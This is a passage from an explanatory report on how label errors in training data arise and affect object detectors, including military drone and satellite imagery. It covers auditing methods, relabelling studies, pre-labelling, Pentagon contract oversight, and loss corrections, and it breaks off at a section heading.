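The auditor draws 500 labels at random. Each of the 15 errors has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the audit misses all of them with probability

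$$0.95^{15}\approx 0.46.$$

A batch may also contain errors even when an audit finds none. If a random sample of $n$ labels contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level. For a sample of 500 labels, that is 0.6%, or 60 errors in the batch of 10,000, more than the number of launcher labels.

Auditing by class, which means drawing a sample from each class of label, fixes much of this. Checking all 50 launcher labels takes a tenth of the original effort and finds all 15 errors. The manager then learns that launcher labels are only 70% accurate, which was not apparent from the overall figure. A random sample of ten launcher labels would have less than a 2% chance of missing every error.

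The results of such an audit need weighting. If the auditor checks the 50 launcher labels and 450 others, 97% of the labels in the sample are right, because the sample contains far more launchers than the batch does. To recover the accuracy of the whole batch, the auditor weights the accuracy $a_k$ of each class $k$ by its number of labels $N_k$:

$$\frac{\sum_k N_k\,a_k}{\sum_k N_k}=\frac{9{,}950\times 1+50\times 0.7}{10{,}000}=99.85\%.$$

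An audit by class can still miss rare objects that were labelled as common ones. If annotators had labelled 15 real launchers "crane", those labels would be mixed in with thousands of correct labels for common classes, and checking the launcher labels would not reveal them. The auditor would need another clue, such as a known launcher base in the frame. An audit of labels also cannot find a vehicle that has no label. To find those, the auditor has to sample whole frames and search them.

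### What relabelling four datasets revealed

The most thorough search of this kind used civilian images. In September 2026, Penquitt and colleagues published new labels for four datasets that researchers use to train and compare detectors. COCO and Pascal VOC consist of everyday photographs, while Cityscapes and KITTI show street scenes.

Crowd workers annotated the images in small tasks. For each image and each class, three people in turn marked the objects of that class with dots. Each could see the earlier dots and had to add any that were missing, including doubtful ones. Two people in turn then drew or corrected a tight box for each dot. At least eleven people then named the class of the object in each box or answered "can't solve". Some objects received as many as 44 answers. Experts looked for remaining gaps and removed duplicate boxes. For the Cityscapes training images, the workers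 kept the original boxes and only added to them. An object entered the new set if more than half of the answers named the same class.

To measure how many objects each set of labels missed, experts counted every visible object in 600 random images from each dataset, or 500 for Cityscapes.

| Dataset | Objects before | Objects after | Change | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
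| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +9% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60% | 41.5% | 11.6% |

Not all of the added objects had been left out of the original labels by mistake. KITTI's first annotators deliberately left some areas of each image unlabelled and marked them "don't care". Excluding those areas reduces the number of missing objects in the training images from 17,371 to 4,933. COCO's annotators could draw one box around a whole crowd. The COCO figures are also hard to reconcile. A 40% increase implies that the old labels lacked at least 29% of the objects in the new set, but the experts estimated the missing share at 13.1%. They apparently used a narrower rule for what to count, since they found about 7.8 objects per image, compared with 10.3 in the new labels.

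Most of the missing objects were small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to at least 80% of the people who labelled them, the number missing fell from 16,219 to 2,685 in COCO and from 22,710 to 961 in KITTI. Missing labels are therefore less of a concern for projects that need to detect only large, obvious objects. Drone video contains many vehicles smaller than 40 pixels, so the higher figures are probably a better guide to the risk there, though nobody seems to have published a similar count for military images.

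Annotators had also skipped many objects that were packed together. Relabelling raised the number of labelled carrots in COCO from 371 to 2,039, and the number of books from 1,161 to 3,218. Annotators could be similarly tempted to label only the front row of vehicles in a tank park.

Wrong class names were much rarer than missing boxes. Among 200 original labels from each dataset, an expert found between one and six that were certainly wrong. Collecting eleven answers per object for the new labels gave a useful record of doubt but no measurable improvement in the class names, although the team had to measure the original and new labels in different ways.

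Even the new labels missed some objects that the original ones included. In COCO, 3,057 of the original boxes had no counterpart in the new set, and on inspection two-thirds of them contained real objects. In Pascal VOC the share was about 95%. Restoring the confirmed objects cut COCO's missed rate from 6.1% to 3.6%. Three rounds of searching and an expert review had missed objects that someone working separately had found years earlier, which is a good reason to have the second annotator start from an image without existing labels.

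The project used 5,000 hours of crowd work at €4.50 an hour. At the speeds it recorded, a KITTI image took about six minutes of human time, with seven classes to search for and eight or nine objects per image. The 150,000 images in Maven's first training sets would need nearly 15,000 hours at that pace, or about eight people for a year. At an assumed $100 an hour for cleared workers, this would cost around $1.5 million. That is small next to a $708 million labelling contract, so finding enough cleared workers could be harder than paying them.

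### Error-finding software

Software can help decide which labels deserve another look. The best-known method, confident learning, flags labels that a trained model finds improbable:

1. Split the data into parts. Train a model on all but one part and have it predict the labels of the part left out. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never trained on it.
2. For each class, take the examples that carry its label and average the probability the model gives to that class. The average is the threshold for the class.
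3. Flag an example if the model gives some other class a probability above that other class's threshold.

In symbols, if $n_k$ examples carry label $k$ and the model gives example $x_i$ a probability $p_k(x_i)$ of belonging to that class, the threshold is

$$t_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}p_k(x_i).$$

Suppose the threshold for "truck" is 70%. If a vehicle is labelled "bus" and the model gives it an 85% chance of being a truck, the software flags the label, but at 60% it would not. Each class needs its own threshold because models tend to give lower probabilities to rare classes. With a single threshold of 80% for every class, the software might never suggest the label "launcher".

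The method is good at finding scattered errors. It would probably flag the 15 cranes labelled as launchers, provided that most other cranes are labelled correctly. But it looks for labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data, so it can miss systematic errors. If every canvas-covered truck is labelled "bus", the model will confidently predict "bus" and flag none of them. If one careful annotator has labelled a few of these trucks correctly, the software may flag those correct labels instead. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) notes that confident learning assumes errors do not depend on the image. This assumption rarely holds exactly, because annotators make more errors on small and shaded objects.

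Detectors need a different method, because when an annotator misses an object, there is no label to check. Schubert and colleagues compare the detector's output with the annotators' labels, calculate the training penalty for each box separately, and flag the boxes with the largest penalties. To test this, they added random errors to two clean datasets by deleting some boxes, shifting others, changing class names and putting boxes around empty background. Their method beat four simpler ones. They also ran it on real datasets and checked 200 flags in each. Up to 71.5% of the flags were genuine errors in the public datasets, and 97% in a private dataset of car-part images.

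Those percentages say how many flags were right, but not how many errors the software overlooked. Penquitt and colleagues could measure both, because they had relabelled the images. They tested three published methods, including the one from Schubert and colleagues, against a very simple alternative, which lists every box that the detector reports and the labels lack, starting with the most confident. The simple list did best on all four datasets:

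| Dataset | Flags that were real errors | Real errors found |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57% | 62% |
| COCO | 38% | 51% |
| Pascal VOC | 37% | 54% |
| Cityscapes | 28% | 44% |

For every 100 errors in Cityscapes, a reviewer would check 156 flags and find 44 of the errors. The scoring was also generous. A flag counted as correct even if it only slightly overlapped the error, and the researchers used the true errors to set the number of flags, which a working team could not do. On COCO, the penalty method found 31% of the errors, and only 14% of its flags marked real errors. It used a different detector from the other methods, which may explain part of the gap.

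The results probably differ from those with planted errors because different objects are missing. Random deletion removes large, clear cars as often as small, dim ones, and a detector easily finds a large car that has no box. People mostly miss objects that are hard to see, and a detector tends to miss them too. Checking flags is still a good use of a reviewer's time if every second or third one reveals an error. But when the software flags no errors, that is weak evidence that the labels are complete.

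### Pre-labels

Many teams now have a model label each frame first, so that people only accept or correct its answers. How much time these pre-labels save depends mostly on how good they are. If drawing a box takes $d$ seconds, checking a proposal takes $a$ seconds, and a share $r$ of the proposals are right, the average time per object is

$$a+(1-r)\,d.$$

If an annotator takes 10 seconds to draw a label and 2 seconds to check one proposed by a model, each object takes 3 seconds on average when 90% of the proposals are right, and 7 seconds when half are. If fewer than 20% are right, ignoring the proposals is faster.

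Measured time savings from model-proposed labels vary. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, cite an image-labelling tool whose developers reported that it was two to six times as fast as manual work, with equal quality. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found a smaller gain for ambiguous videos. Over 180 sessions, the proposed labels cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%, but more than a quarter of the annotators were no faster with them.

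Annotators who check a model's proposed labels may approve wrong ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked a model's labels on tables of emissions data. Some only had to mark wrong labels, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections left more errors in place, apparently because each error they reported meant more work. They also changed fewer correct labels. Participants' attitudes to AI also affected their answers, but the model's performance on the first three screens did not. A manager therefore can't count on annotators to become warier after seeing a model fail. It may help to let annotators reject a box with one click and have someone else redraw it.

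The relabelling project directly measured how much a proposed class influenced workers' answers. Its workers normally saw a proposed class, based on the dot that an earlier worker had placed. For about 1,000 objects from each dataset, and from each group of classes in COCO, Penquitt and colleagues also had eleven people choose a class without seeing a proposal. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposed class received 90% of the answers when people could see it and 73% when they could not. The gap was 7 percentage points in Pascal VOC and 3 points for vehicles in COCO. There was no sign of an effect in KITTI. Working without proposals took about twice as long.

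The 3-point pull for vehicles was measured on workers telling cars from buses, trucks and other everyday types. Telling a fuel truck from a cargo truck at a distance is more like telling a cup from a bowl, so a proposal could sway many more answers. The proposals in this experiment also came from people. A model's mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern, so annotators who accept them would add systematic errors to the next version's training data. Pre-labels can also inflate agreement between annotators, because two people may accept the same wrong box.

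Better displays can reduce the problem. Labelling tools often show a model's confidence in an object's class but not in the position of the box's edges. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) found that reviewers who could see which boxes had uncertain positions worked faster and produced better labels. Each session lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people come to rely on the cues too much. The cues also don't help reviewers find objects that the model missed. To find those, annotators have to search the frame as if it had no labels, a step that pre-labels seem to make unnecessary.

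### How far models have replaced manual labelling

Some teams use no new manual labels. Cook and Klawa describe general-purpose vision models that labelled images on their own, and a smaller detector trained on the results. They warn that somebody still has to check such labels. *Active Learning Meets Foundation Models*, a 2025 set of slides by Burges, Dias and colleagues, covers work on satellite and aerial images done partly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Some general models described an image's contents well but drew no boxes, while others outlined objects well but were poor at telling them apart. The researchers therefore combined the two kinds and had people label selected images. Vision models have improved since then, so this division may already be out of date.

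Public evidence suggests that defence labelling combines people and models. When NGA invited bids for its Sequoia contract in 2024, Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort* reported that the winner "will use manual inputs to label data". Enabled Intelligence won the contract and has since turned to Seekr for AI agents, but neither company seems to have published figures on how many labels now start as a model's proposal or how many of those proposals people change.

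Other announcements about AI and military data can be mistaken for news of automated labelling. *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors* (Host, 2026) reports that the US Air Force wants companies to help it use AI to tag its data, meaning to sort incoming information into categories such as medical data and planning. In March 2026 NGA asked industry for software that extracts features from imagery and maps, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*. The software is meant to produce geospatial data rather than label training images.

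The war in Ukraine has produced far more video than people could label by hand. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of drone footage to train AI models for drones. At one frame per second, the footage comes to 1.8 billion frames. Labelling them at a minute each would take 30 million hours, or a year's work for 15,000 people. The company must therefore leave most of the labelling to models or label only a small part of the footage, and will probably do both.

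*Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine's training platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds more than 5 million labelled battlefield frames, with classes including tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed drones. Livingstone does not report who or what labelled the frames, or how anyone checked them. British companies will be able to train models on the data inside a secure perimeter but not download it, so they will have to do any audit of the labels there.

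### Quotas and the choice of images

With so much footage, choosing what to label can matter as much as labelling it well. Cook and Klawa argue that labelling programmes choose badly because they measure success by the number of labels, the share of tasks completed or the cost per label. These measures all reward labelling easy images. Annotators label those first, and continue long after the model has stopped learning from them. An ambiguous object slows the count, so annotators are more likely to skip it than to ask for a better definition. They seldom hear where the model is failing, so they don't know which images would improve it.

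In place of a quota, Cook and Klawa propose labelling an image $x$ only if

$$\frac{\Delta\text{Perf}(x)}{C(x)}>\tau,$$

where $\Delta\text{Perf}(x)$ is the improvement in the model that they expect from labelling it, $C(x)$ is the cost, and $\tau$ is a threshold that depends on the budget. Labelling stops when no remaining image clears the threshold. One of their examples is a rare surveillance aircraft, partly hidden on a desert airstrip, which the model has mistaken for a cargo plane. An expert may need a long time to label it, but it goes to the front of the queue. A well-lit commercial jet of a type the model already handles can wait.

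Suppose the hidden aircraft takes ten minutes to label and the jet takes one, but labeling the hidden aircraft improves the model 50 times as much. Under a quota, an hour spent on jets counts as 60 labels, while an hour spent on hidden aircraft counts as six. A system based on model improvement per minute would rate the hidden aircraft five times as high as the jet.

Nobody knows how much labelling an image will improve the model until the image is labelled and the model retrained. Cook and Klawa estimate the improvement from signs such as the model's uncertainty, its disagreements with annotators and its past failures on similar images. Uncertainty can mislead. A model may be uncertain about a frame because it is too blurred for anyone to label, so sending it to an expert wastes the expert's time. And a model that has learned to classify canvas-covered trucks as buses is not uncertain about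 them, so its uncertainty will not lead to those images being selected for labelling. A team that follows the rule should still label some frames at random to find failures that these signs miss. It also needs a random sample for its test set, because a set full of hidden aircraft would not show how the detector performs on ordinary days.

To test their approach, Cook and Klawa ranked the images in a dataset by how much they differed from one another and by how much models disagreed about them. A model trained on the top 20% performed within 5% of one trained on the full dataset. They say that in some configurations such models did better than the full-data model on rare classes and unusual cases, but they give no figures. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that models trained on 20% to 40% of the data "match or exceed" the full-data results.

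The experiment is hard to assess because Cook and Klawa do not name the dataset or compare their result with a random 20% of the data, which would show whether careful selection helped. They cite an earlier study in which 30% of the data, chosen mostly at random or evenly, was enough for over 95% of the accuracy achieved with all of it. Much of their saving could therefore come from redundancy in the dataset rather than from how they selected the data. Klawa works for Figure Eight Federal, a labelling contractor. A contractor paid by the label would lose money if customers followed this advice, but one that sells expert selection would gain. Their account of quotas is plausible and draws on experience with labelling for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, but they offer no data on how common such quotas are.

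### What the inspector general examined

The 2022 report by the DoD Inspector General is the fullest public account of how the Pentagon checked its contractors' work on Maven. It covers three contracts with ECS Federal, one with MORSE Corporation, and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. The inspectors concluded that officials had monitored all five in line with procurement rules. Maven's chief served as technical monitor. He and an Army representative met the contractors every week, and he used test reports and the algorithms' results in his inspections.

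Ordinary procurement practice did not cover AI development well, so the Maven team invented its own metrics and procedures, but it did not write them down. The inspectors thought the methods worked, and they closed their recommendation about documentation after the team supplied a description of roles, a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide. They also recommended that the Pentagon's acquisition office study Maven's methods for use elsewhere, and the office agreed.

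It is unclear whether anyone examined the labels. The inspectors' list of the documents they obtained includes work statements, surveillance plans, progress reports, invoices, appointment letters and presentations, but no sample of labels. The released text never mentions labels or annotation, but the Pentagon blacked out parts of the report, and an earlier evaluation of Maven, from 2019, is classified. The inspectors were asking whether officials had followed the rules for monitoring contracts, which officials can do even when the labels are wrong. The team's regular checks of the algorithms might also have missed bad labels. When Cook and Klawa planted the same errors in training and validation data, their models still appeared to perform well.

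Each surveillance plan in these contracts already sets performance standards and an "acceptable quality level" for what the contractor delivers, and these could be used to check labels. For a labelling contract, the level would have to apply to each class separately. The batch with the mislabelled cranes would easily meet an overall accuracy requirement of 99%, even though three in ten of its launcher labels are wrong.

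## How label errors change what a detector learns

Some wrong labels get past every check and into the training data. The harm they do depends less on their total number than on whether they outnumber the correct labels on objects that look the same.

### When errors cancel out

With enough examples, random errors in fewer than half of the labels don't change a model's choice between two classes, but they do change its scores. Let $p$ be the share of military trucks in a group that look alike. If annotators mislabel a fraction $e$ of all trucks at random, the model learns to give this group a military score of

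$$q=e+(1-2e)\,p.$$

If $e$ is 20%, the scores can only lie between 20% and 80%. The officer in the earlier example, who accepts a possible target only if it scores above 90%, would never accept one, and the analyst who looks at everything that scores above 10% would have to look at every truck. Someone who knows the error rate can undo the distortion by calculating $p=(q-e)/(1-2e)$.

Errors that run in one direction also move the decision. Suppose annotators label 40% of military trucks civilian but never make the opposite mistake. Now $q=0.6p$, which exceeds 50% only when $p$ exceeds 83%. An unmistakably military truck scores 60%, so the model still reports it, but a truck with a 70% chance of being military scores 42% and passes as civilian. In general, if annotators mislabel a fraction $a$ of military trucks and $b$ of civilian ones, and $a+b$ is below 1, the model says "military" only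 when

$$p>\frac{\tfrac12-b}{1-a-b}.$$

A developer who knows about the 40% bias can lower the cut-off from 50% to 30%, which restores the original decisions. This correction doesn't work when the errors depend on a truck's appearance. If annotators label every canvas-covered truck civilian, the model gives all such trucks a military score near zero, and no cut-off will separate the military ones from the civilian ones.

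With more than two classes, random errors do even less damage because they are spread over several wrong answers. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* that, with a suitable loss, a model can tolerate evenly spread errors in up to $(K-1)/K$ of the labels, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, the limit is 90%. At an error rate of 80%, the correct label is still the most common for each type, with 20% of the labels, while each of the nine wrong ones gets only about 9%. But if all the errors go to a single look-alike, as when annotators mistake small boats for buoys, the correct label is no longer the most common once the error rate reaches 50%.

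### Memorisation and rare classes

These results describe an ideal model with unlimited data. Real training fell short of that ideal in an experiment with radar images. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, randomly changed 40% of the training labels in MSTAR, a public dataset with ten types of military vehicle and 2,747 training images. Each type kept its correct label on 60% of its images, against about 4% for each wrong label, so an ideal model would have lost no accuracy. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 77.9%. Fu and colleagues give no figure for ordinary training without label errors, but their own method reached 98.1% with the same faulty labels, so the images contain enough information to do much better.

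Memorisation explains much of the shortfall. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (Chadwick and Newman, 2019) describes a network as learning simple patterns first and memorising individual examples later. A model with millions of weights can use an accidental detail, such as a patch of speckle in the background, to match one image to its wrong label. It may then give the wrong answer for new images that share the detail. Stopping training early limits this, but a developer normally decides when to stop by watching the score on held-back labels, which may contain the same errors.

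Label errors harm the detection of rare classes more because those classes have fewer correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the wrong labels will outnumber the right ones about 2% of the time among 25 launchers of similar appearance, and about 16% of the time among five.

Mislabelled examples of a common class can also outnumber correctly labelled examples of a rare one. If a dataset holds 10,000 trucks and 50 launchers, and annotators confuse the two 1% of the time in each direction, about 100 trucks will be labelled "launcher", making about two-thirds of the launcher labels wrong. A model with unlimited data could still learn to tell the two apart, since the mislabelled trucks look like all the other trucks, but a model with only 50 real launchers to learn from may not.

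### Missing boxes

When an object's box is missing from the training labels, the detector learns to treat the object as background. Chadwick and Newman measured the effect on street scenes from the KITTI dataset. They removed training boxes at random and scored the detector on cars by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The score was 0.629 with the original labels, 0.593 with a quarter of the boxes missing and 0.518 with half of them missing.

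An experiment closer to military use gave a more worrying result. In *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*, Koksal, Ince and Alatan (2020), sponsored by the Turkish defence company ASELSAN, trained a widely used detector to find small drones in thermal video. They kept 30% of their 100 videos for testing and planted errors only in the training labels. They removed some boxes from randomly chosen frames and others from runs of consecutive frames, such as the last 25 of every 100. People and tracking software tend to miss objects in runs, because whatever hides a drone in one frame usually hides it in the next.

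The table gives the share of drones the detector found with the usual confidence cut-off of 0.5 and with a cut-off chosen to keep false alarms at 2.4 a minute.

| Training labels | Found, cut-off 0.5 | False alarms per minute, cut-off 0.5 | Adjusted cut-off | Found, adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 2.4 | 0.50 | 97.5% |
| 25% of boxes missing at random | 94.1% | 0.3 | 0.40 | 97.2% |
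| 25% missing in runs | 83.2% | 1.0 | 0.38 | 90.8% |
| 50% missing in runs | 34.7% | 0.9 | 0.30 | 56.0% |
| Random extra boxes, 25% of frames | 97.8% | 9.7 | 0.72 | 94.1% |
| Random extra boxes, 50% of frames | 95.6% | 18.8 | 0.68 | 92.2% |
| Boxes shifted, typically by 10% of size | 29.9% | 1.1 | 0.30 | 87.8% |

Randomly missing boxes did almost no harm once the cut-off was adjusted, much as the formula suggests. If a quarter of the boxes are missing, the learned score is $0.75p$, so a cut-off of 0.375 should restore the original decisions. Koksal and colleagues needed 0.40. Runs of consecutive missing boxes did lasting damage because they removed certain views of the drone. In thermal video at 30 frames a second, a frame with a randomly missing box has nearly identical, labelled frames on either side. When 50 boxes in a row are missing, a drone that turns or crosses a cloud during that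 time may be treated as background every time the detector sees it in that position in training.

Tests on aerial photographs also show that randomly missing boxes do fairly little harm. *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (Bernhard and Schubert, 2022) used about 500 training images with ten classes of object, including ships, vehicles and storage tanks. Removing half of the boxes lowered average precision from 94.2 to 85.2 on a scale of 100. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the objects averaged only 12.7 pixels across, and removing 60% of the boxes lowered the score by less than 2 points. However, the score started at only about 16, so a 2-point drop would be an eighth of it.

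These figures are less reassuring than they look, for two reasons. First, average precision depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, so it barely changes when every score falls by the same proportion. A unit that keeps its cut-off at 0.5 would still lose detections, as the drone results show. Second, people mostly miss small, crowded and half-hidden objects, and may miss more of these than they label. Detectors trained on KITTI's original labels did far worse when tested on the completed labels of Penquitt and colleagues, as expected if the detectors had learned to ignore the objects that annotators skipped. However, many of those objects were in areas that KITTI's annotators left out on purpose.

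### Extra boxes

Boxes placed at random over empty ground do little harm, because the patches inside them have nothing in common for a detector to learn. When Bernhard and Schubert doubled the number of boxes in their training data this way, the score fell by only 0.2 points. Chadwick and Newman's detector scored 0.560 when a quarter of the images had an extra box and 0.587 when half did. More errors should not improve the score, so their results probably vary by a few hundredths between training runs by chance.

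In real datasets, extra boxes are more likely to be around things that resemble the target, such as shed roofs. Koksal and colleagues tried to imitate this by choosing high-contrast patches and tracking them from frame to frame. The detector trained with these boxes found 95.6% of the drones, more than with random boxes, and they concluded that their false objects had not been convincing enough. The harm from a few hundred boxes around roofs that resemble the target is therefore still unknown.

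### Badly placed boxes

Zhu and colleagues measured how placement errors affect the detection of tiny objects by randomly moving and resizing every training box. With changes of up to 10% of the object's size, or about one pixel, the score of one of their two detectors fell from 45.0 to 44.0. It fell to 29.0 with changes of up to 30%, still less than four pixels, and to 15.4 at 40%. Smaller errors had less effect on the detection of larger objects. Bernhard and Schubert's detector lost 2 points when box edges moved by up to 20% of the object's size, but 22 points at 40%.

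Because these errors go in all directions, they partly average out in training, and Zhu and colleagues show examples where the detector's boxes fit better than the labels it trained on. But a displaced box around a tiny object covers a good deal of background and leaves part of the object outside. Training then rewards the detector for reporting bare ground and penalises it for reporting the object, which lowers its confidence. For example, after training on shifted boxes, the drone detector found only 30% of drones at the usual cut-off, but 88% at a cut-off of 0.30.

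Very small box errors may improve detection if they change on every pass through the training data. *NBBOX* (Kim, Kim and Jeon, 2024), which South Korea's Agency for Defense Development funded, reports that randomly shifting boxes in aerial images by up to one pixel and resizing them by up to 1%, with new changes on each pass, improved detection, while large distortions made it worse. An annotator's mistake, by contrast, stays the same on every pass, so the detector can memorise it.

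Faulty equipment can misplace all the bounding boxes at once. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) deals with drones that carry a colour camera and a thermal camera. If the cameras are misaligned, boxes drawn on one camera's image are in the wrong place on the other's. Most remedies use a large number of correct boxes to identify the bad ones, but in this case there are no correct boxes. If the shift is always in the same direction, the detector will learn the shift.

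### Wrong classes

When Zhu and colleagues gave 40% of the objects a random wrong class, the average scores of their two detectors fell from 17.0 to 14.1 and from 15.8 to 13.7. The effect varied by class. In the second detector, the score for vehicles, a common class, fell from 24.5 to 24.2, while the score for swimming pools, a rare one, fell from 4.7 to zero. This is only weak evidence for the argument about rare classes, because the same detector's pool score rose to 6.5 when 10% of the labels were wrong, and the other detector's pool score only fell from 17.1 to 15.2 at 40%.

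Consistent swaps do more damage. Chadwick and Newman picked images at random and replaced every class name in them with the next name on the list. When they did this to half of the images, the score for cars fell from 0.629 to 0.385, the largest drop from any single kind of error they tested. At that rate, a car is about as likely to be labeled with the next name as with "car", so a detector can't learn from the labels which name is correct.

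Real datasets usually contain several kinds of error, and *Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier studies for testing only some of them. The combined effect can be larger than the separate effects added together. In Bernhard and Schubert's tests, removing half of the boxes lowered performance by 9 points and moving box edges by up to 40% lowered it by 22, but doing both lowered it by 44.

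### Satellite images and large pretrained models

*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (Saif, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining on huge image collections makes models less sensitive to bad labels, using about 10,000 training runs on satellite, aerial and radar images. The models labelled each pixel, for example as burnt land, flood water or building, instead of drawing boxes around objects.

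They introduced four kinds of error: shifted labels, coarse labels, loose outlines and missing objects. To compare them fairly, they adjusted each kind until the faulty labels overlapped the correct ones by the same average ratio, 0.70. Across nine datasets, the errors lowered scores by between 2 and 15 points on average. Random shifts did the least harm on all nine, while coarse labels or missing objects did the most on seven. Object size can explain why this differs from the results on tiny objects. A burnt area hundreds of pixels wide hardly changes when its outline moves a little, whereas a shifted box can miss a 12-pixel vehicle almost entirely.

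The choice of pretraining made little difference to how much accuracy the models lost. On eight of the nine datasets, the losses of a model pretrained on satellite images and a similar one pretrained on web images differed by no more than 3 points. The models that did best with clean labels generally also did best with faulty ones. When the researchers froze the pretrained layers so that the faulty labels could not alter them, the models lost less accuracy, but on the aerial land-cover images they were still less accurate than models without frozen layers.

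Some evidence suggests that bad labels mainly affect a network's later layers. *LandSegmenter* (2025) cites work in which errors in pretraining labels had less effect on the layers closest to the image, which remained useful afterwards. That would make rough labels more acceptable for pretraining than for the final training on military classes.

Saif and colleagues also trained models on real faulty labels, such as old land-cover maps. On four of five datasets, these lowered performance more than the planted errors did. In the Chesapeake region of the United States, performance fell by 21.4 points with the real labels and 12.1 with the planted errors. But the real labels there were also less accurate than the planted ones, and adjusting for that nearly eliminated the difference.

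### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, the training program can correct for these errors. In the example where annotators label 40% of military trucks as civilian, the program multiplies the model's military score $s$ by 0.6 before comparing it with the label. Annotators label a share $0.6p$ of the trucks as military, so the loss is smallest when $0.6s=0.6p$, and the model learns the true probability $p$ despite the biased labels.

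The developer has to estimate the error rate, usually from gold labels. With 100 military trucks whose identity is certain, an estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If the true rate is 40% but the developer assumes 30%, the model will classify a truck as military when $p$ exceeds 58%. If the developer assumes 50%, the threshold will be 42%. Both thresholds are much better than the uncorrected 83%, so even a rough estimate helps.

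This correction also assumes that the error rate is the same for every truck in the class. If the mislabeled 40% are all canvas-covered trucks, none of those trucks is labeled "military", and multiplying the score by 0.6 cannot change that. The correction also inflates the scores of all the other trucks. Chadwick and Newman add that tables of class confusion are hard to apply to boxes that are the wrong size or in the wrong place.

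Another approach is to use a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels in the first place. The usual penalty is $-\log f$, where $f$ is the score the model gives to the labelled class. If a model gives a wrong label a score of 1%, the penalty is 4.6, and it keeps growing as the score approaches zero, so training pulls hard toward memorising that label. Zang and colleagues use $1-f$ instead, which can never exceed 1. Over all $K$ classes these penalties always add up to $K-1$. If errors strike a fraction $\varphi$ of the labels and spread evenly, the average penalty for an example is therefore

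$$\left(1-\frac{K\varphi}{K-1}\right)\ell+\varphi,$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty under the correct label. As long as the bracket is positive, whatever makes $\ell$ smallest also makes the whole expression smallest, which is where the limit of $(K-1)/K$ comes from.

On real radar echoes with deliberately added label errors, this loss did better than four alternatives. But when errors favour particular classes, the proof also requires that a model could classify every example perfectly. Zang and colleagues say that deep networks can easily meet this condition. A powerful network can fit its training data, but it can't identify the owner of an unmarked truck if nothing in the image shows who owns it. For a truck with a 70% chance of being military, and the 40% bias used earlier, the new loss gives the same wrong answer as the old one. Saif and colleagues tried two other error-tolerant losses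 on satellite and aerial images, and neither reduced the average drop in performance caused by label errors by more than 1.2 points.

### Dropping or correcting suspect labels

A training program can also ignore labels that look wrong. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side on the same examples. Each picks the examples with the smallest loss, and the other learns only from those. The share they leave out starts at zero and rises to the estimated share of wrong labels. The method relies on wrong labels being harder to learn than right ones. It therefore assumes that fewer than half the labels are wrong and that the wrong ones don't form a pattern of their own.

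Correct labels on unusual objects are also hard to learn. Suppose 1,000 labels include 100 errors and 50 correctly labelled launchers, and all 150 have a similarly high loss. A program that drops 100 of these 150 will discard about 33 launchers and keep about 33 errors. Zhu and colleagues note that methods based on a model's confidence favour large objects and common classes for this reason. Their method limits the problem by comparing each score with the usual score for that class.

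Fu and colleagues show that the kind of label error affects how well training methods can handle it. They tested eight existing methods, most of which drop or down-weight suspect examples, on the radar images of military vehicles. When 40% of the labels were wrong at random, seven of the eight beat ordinary training, by 9 to 19 points. When the same share of labels was swapped between similar vehicles, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four of the eight did worse than ordinary training. A T-72 labeled "T-62" is close enough to a real T-62 that its loss hardly stands out. The best of the eight gained 11 points on these swapped labels, while Fu and colleagues' own method, which also uses physical features of the radar echo, gained 14.

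Some methods correct faulty labels instead of dropping them. Bernhard and Schubert start with a detector trained on the faulty labels. For each labelled box, they average the detector's overlapping boxes and use the result as the new label. They also add a box wherever the detector confidently finds an object that has no label. A second detector learns from the corrected labels, and the first is gradually updated to match it, which keeps sudden mistakes from reinforcing themselves.

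They tried this on aerial images of Edmonton, Canada, using labels from the city's tree register, which had inaccurate positions and omitted trees on private land. Ordinary training scored 42.7 and the corrected training scored 79.8, one of the largest gains on real label errors in this literature. It worked because the register contained enough trees to teach a detector what a tree looks like, and trees on private land look much like those on the street. The method may not work as well when the labels omit an enemy's camouflaged vehicles, because those don't look like the ones parked in the open.

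### Using a small clean set

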